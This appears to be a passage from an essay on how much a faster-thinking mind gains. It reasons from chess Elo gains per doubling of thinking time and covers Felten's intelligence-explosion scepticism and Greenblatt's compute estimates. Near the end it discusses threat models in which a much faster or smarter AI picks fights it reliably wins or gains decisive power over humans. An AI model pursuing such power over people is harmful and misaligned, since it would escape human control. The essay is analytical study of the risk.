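Chess also gives a player only one attempt at each move, while a mathematician can throw away any number of failed proofs. A commenter on the 2026 post *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* pointed out that even a 1% chance of solving a hard problem can be valuable to someone who can try again. If the attempts were independent, at least one out of a thousand would almost certainly succeed. But people tend to repeat their mistakes, so a thousand attempts by one fast mind would be worth less than a thousand independent ones.

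### Time to study

More time on the clock lets a player think longer during a game, but it doesn't give them more time to study between games. A mind running a thousand times faster would have more time for both. In the week between two tournaments, it would have the equivalent of 19 years to learn openings, practise endgames and review its old games. None of the measurements of thinking time include this benefit.

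It could be large if the differences between players come mostly from training. A reader of Grace's *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015) suggested that the best chess players may be much better trained than others without being much more intelligent. If so, a fast mind could close much of the gap quickly. But many people study chess for decades without becoming grandmasters. A fast learner would also have few opponents at its own speed and might have to practise mostly against itself, and self-play left KataGo with a serious weakness.

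In a 1998 message to a mailing list, Bostrom used psychology's distinction between crystallised intelligence, which depends on knowledge and conceptual tools, and fluid intelligence, which is closer to raw processing power. He argued that a gifted child from ancient Rome who grew up today could do the same things as people now, because the increase since then has mainly been in crystallised intelligence. More study would give a fast mind more crystallised intelligence, but it wouldn't necessarily improve the quality of its thinking in other ways.

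Knowledge can still make an enormous difference. Yudkowsky argues that time is what mainly separates the 21st century from the 11th, because inventors had to make many discoveries one after another. No one could invent the transistor before someone had discovered electricity. At a million times human speed, the period from Socrates' birth to Alan Turing's death would take about 21 hours. Chess players can also build on earlier discoveries, but a single timed game gives them little chance to do this.

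### Whether a steady Elo gain is slow

In January 2018 Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, used chess to argue against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines that design better ones still. In a post for CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, he pointed out that the Elo ratings of chess programs had risen in nearly a straight line for over 30 years, while computing power and algorithm performance had grown exponentially.

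Designing machines might work the same way, with exponential increases in a machine's intelligence bringing only steady improvements in its designs. In Felten's model, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. Intelligence at time T is then roughly proportional to T × log T, which grows only slightly faster than linearly. Felten claimed only that this is plausible and that people who believe in an intelligence explosion have to show otherwise.

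Some readers objected that a straight line in Elo represents exponential improvement, because Elo is a logarithm of odds. If each doubling of speed adds 70 points, it multiplies the odds by 10^(70/400), or about 1.5. For a player who thinks k times faster than an otherwise identical opponent,

odds = 10^(70 × log2(k) / 400) = k^0.58

| Speed-up | Elo gain | Odds against the original player | Expected score |
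|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 8 | 210 | 3.3 to 1 | 77% |
| 32 | 350 | 7.5 to 1 | 88% |
| 1,024 | 700 | 56 to 1 | 98% |

On this scale the improvement doesn't look slow, although the odds still grow less than proportionally with speed. At 100 points per doubling, the exponent rises to 0.83 and the player who is a thousand times faster has odds of 316 to 1. The odds become proportional to speed at 120 points per doubling, which is the rate in Christiano's game of drawing random numbers.

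In CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten replied by inventing a second scale, ExpElo, which is the exponential of Elo and makes exactly the same predictions. Taking the exponential of any measure that grows linearly gives one that grows exponentially, so the question is which scale is more natural. Felten chose Elo because chess officials had adopted it long before anyone used it to argue about AI, and because the US federation's classes of players are evenly spaced on it.

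A reader, Sami Liedes, answered that games only show which players are better, so any number attached to the ranking is arbitrary. Felten accepted that this was arguably right for chess, but said other tasks have a natural measure, such as the share of images a recognition system gets wrong.

Chess officials chose the Elo scale because they needed a convenient way to rank players. That is little evidence about which scale would suit machine design, and the scale makes a great difference in Felten's model. If the rate of improvement followed the odds instead of Elo, it would be proportional to intelligence to the power 0.58. Intelligence would then grow roughly as T to the power 2.4, much faster than T × log T but without an explosion. At 120 points per doubling, growth would be exponential, and above that rate intelligence would become infinite in a finite time. Chess engines at slow speeds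 usually gain less than 120 points, but KataGo gains 148 to 240 in Go, so whether the model predicts an explosion on this scale depends on the game.

If the Elo gains shrink towards zero, changing the scale doesn't help. If they fall by 15% per doubling from 100 points, the odds can never exceed 26 to 1. Felten similarly pointed out that perfect play is a limit on either scale. He imagined a player who makes a mistake once every two games and therefore plays about half of them perfectly. That player should score at least 25% against a perfect opponent, so the perfect opponent would be rated at most about 200 points higher.

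Felten thought Regan's research on error rates suggested that perfect play would be rated about 3600. On that estimate, the 2000-rated player could gain at most 1,600 points from any speed-up, so gains of 100 per doubling would have to end by the sixteenth doubling. Felten also expected chess programs to stop improving within a few years, but they improved for longer than that. Stockfish 17, released in 2024, was clearly stronger than Stockfish 14.

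### Speed, size and quality

Bostrom wrote in 1998 that no amount of extra speed would turn a dog's brain into the equivalent of a human one. He then called speed superintelligence "weak" and quality superintelligence "strong", but doubted there was a clear line between them. He had noted in *Genius dogs* (1997) that an ordinary person with enough scrap paper can carry out the steps of any computer program. So, given enough time, a person could work through a strong superintelligence's program by hand and do everything it could do.

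By hippke's estimate, Stockfish 8 plays at about 2850 if it examines 83,000 nodes per move. If a person could work through that search on paper at one node an hour, each move would take nine and a half years without a break. At a thousand times the speed, a move would take three and a half days. At a million times, it would take five minutes, which is twice the average time per move in a classical game.

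This person would play nearly as well as the world champion without understanding the moves. But if the gains from ordinary thinking shrank by 15% per doubling, a millionfold speed-up would take a 2000-rated player only to 2545. A mind that can switch to a better method may therefore gain much more from extreme speed than any curve for its usual method suggests. However, this person starts with the finished program, which took programmers many years to develop.

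According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom's book makes a similar distinction. A fast mind and a qualitatively better one have different "direct reach", meaning they are good at different tasks, but the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually create the other.

Chess programs gained 30 to 60 Elo points from each doubling of hardware. Grace, writing for the research project AI Impacts, compared this with her very rough estimate that people would gain about 300 from a doubling of brain size. If that estimate is right, an AI that worked more like a human brain might improve faster than chess programs did.

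Brain size typically differs from the average by about 10%, so she calculated that doubling it is a change of about seven standard deviations on a logarithmic scale. Brain size has a correlation of about a third with intelligence, so she expected the doubling to add about two standard deviations of intelligence. She then used an estimate from Levitt's book *Genius in Chess* that this gain is worth 300 Elo points, though she described the estimate as unjustified.

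This is a weak basis for a comparison. The correlation comes from people whose brains differ in size by perhaps 10 or 20%, and it may not hold for a brain twice the normal size. It also doesn't show that larger brains cause higher intelligence, because, as Yudkowsky notes, factors such as childhood nutrition could affect both. People also gain about 100 Elo points from a doubling of thinking time, so the engine figure of 30 to 60 understates what a faster human mind would gain.

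If 300 is nevertheless correct, doubling the 2000-rated player's brain size would add as much Elo as thinking eight times faster, assuming a constant 100 points per doubling of speed. If the gains shrank by 15% with each doubling, the player would have to think about 25 times faster to match it. If they shrank by 30%, no increase in speed would match it.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has divided expected progress in AI into more copies, higher speed and better quality. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, he considers systems that already match the best human researchers. He guesses that ten times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) could provide three times as many copies, each running 1.25 times faster, and raise quality by about 1.2 standard deviations. He based the last figure partly on exam results,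 where GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation above GPT-3.5 with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute.

Speed accounts for little of this improvement when it is converted to Elo. A speed-up of 1.25 is about a third of a doubling, or about 32 points at 100 points per doubling. The increase in quality would be worth about 360 points, using Grace's rough figure of 300 Elo points for a standard deviation of chess strength. But this doesn't show that speed is inherently less useful, because Greenblatt chose this split between speed and quality as one plausible option, and developers could put more of the progress into speed.

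Greenblatt also imagines his systems starting out very fast, with 20,000 copies that each get through work 50 times faster than a person, partly because they never rest. After a millionfold increase in effective compute, there would be about 20 million copies at 200 times human speed. He thinks people could not keep up with such systems in fields where each step depends on many earlier ones, unless they deliberately slowed the work down.

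Yudkowsky ranks the options as "quantity < (size, speed) < quality". He argues that speed is worth more than extra workers because one fast processor can do the work of several slow ones, but not always the reverse. His example is a 1999 internet game in which Kasparov played a team of more than 50,000 people, who chose their moves by majority vote. The team played far better than its strongest members would have individually, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions, which makes the result much weaker evidence.

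Yudkowsky expects an intelligence explosion driven by better algorithms. He writes that "sped-up humans would not constitute superintelligences", and that the species that dominates the planet is not the one with the fastest neurons. So someone can accept the sceptical argument about speed and still expect machines to become far more capable than people.

### Were old chess engines superhuman but slow?

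Computers usually do the tasks they have mastered much faster than people do. In an online debate about whether this is always true, one participant offered the chess engines of 1997 as a counterexample. On a home computer they played at about 2400 to 2500 Elo, but with enough extra time they could supposedly have matched the best humans, which would mean they could play superhuman chess, only very slowly. The participant added that people tend not to say a computer can do a task until it does it at a normal speed, which would make the claim true almost by definition.

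The equivalent time odds depend on how much the engines gained from each doubling of thinking time. An engine would need about 50 times as long to get from 2450 to Kasparov's level of about 2850 if it gained 70 points per doubling, and about 2,200 times as long if it gained the 36 points that hippke's data suggest for Rebel 6. Both figures assume that the gain per doubling stays constant and that ratings from separate pools are comparable, so even the range between them is uncertain.

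Another participant doubted that extra time would have been enough. Home computers had perhaps 16 megabytes of memory, so a long search would have run out of room to store its results. An engine can keep going by overwriting old results, but it becomes less efficient because it has to search some positions again. The second objection was that people made better use of long thinking times. They examined far fewer positions than an engine but chose them better, so they could follow the important lines further. On this view, the engines' best chance was in fast games.

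Part of the disagreement came from not distinguishing extra time for the engine alone from extra time for both sides. An engine with a month per move might beat a person who had three minutes but lose to one who also had a month. Rebel 10's 1998 match with Anand slightly supports the idea that people gained more when both sides had longer. But for a machine that thinks much faster than people, the relevant comparison is the one where only the machine gets more time.

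Calling a program superhuman but slow means very little without a limit on time, because even the simplest exhaustive search would eventually qualify. But if the engines of 1997 needed only 50 or 2,000 times as long to surpass Kasparov, faster computers could have taken them past him with the same software. Speed alone could then have been enough for a program to overtake the best human, provided its method made good use of extra time.

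### Work that is less like chess

Many adults can always draw at noughts and crosses, so a faster mind would gain nothing there. Chess leaves people much more room to improve, though strong engines are now close enough to perfect play that they draw most of their games. Science and business often have no such obvious limit, and a fast mind could choose the problems where speed helps most. Yudkowsky gives mathematics as an example of a field where researchers are limited almost entirely by how fast they can think.

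There is some evidence of diminishing returns outside games. Thompson and colleagues found that exponential increases in computing power brought roughly linear improvements in several fields, though better methods arrived at the same time. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) argues more generally that predictions of rapid self-improvement rest on poorly supported assumptions about growth. However, the assumption that other fields work like chess is also poorly supported.

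Recent writers seem to rely more on AI test scores than on chess results at different thinking times. *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* starts by observing that an AI's chance of passing a given test rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows exponentially. The Elo formula gives the same kind of curve when each doubling of thinking time adds a constant number of points. The post estimates very roughly that a tenfold increase in effective training compute adds the equivalent of 50 IQ points, and concludes that even exponential growth in computing would produce only steady growth in intelligence.

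A commenter objected that the curves may reflect the tests more than AI. Test designers mix easy and hard questions so that scores don't reach the maximum too soon, and a fixed test leaves less to gain as scores improve.

The post argues that a more intelligent opponent could still be very dangerous even if intelligence grows slowly on this scale. As with Elo ratings, the difference between two opponents decides a contest, and an AI 100 IQ points above a person could pick situations in which it would reliably win. The post lists speed as an advantage an AI might have on top of its IQ.

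Speed alone might give an AI a decisive advantage. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that strong superiority in only one or two respects could be enough. Human groups have often gained power over others through fairly small advantages in technology or planning, and the laws of physics allow minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than people.

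In chess, thinking 10,000 times faster would add about 1,330 Elo points if each doubling of speed added 100, or about 500 if the gain shrank by 15% with each doubling. Against an equally skilled opponent, the faster player's expected score would be more than 99% with constant gains and about 95% with shrinking ones. Against an opponent 600 points more skilled, it would still be over 98% with constant gains, but only about 36% with shrinking ones.
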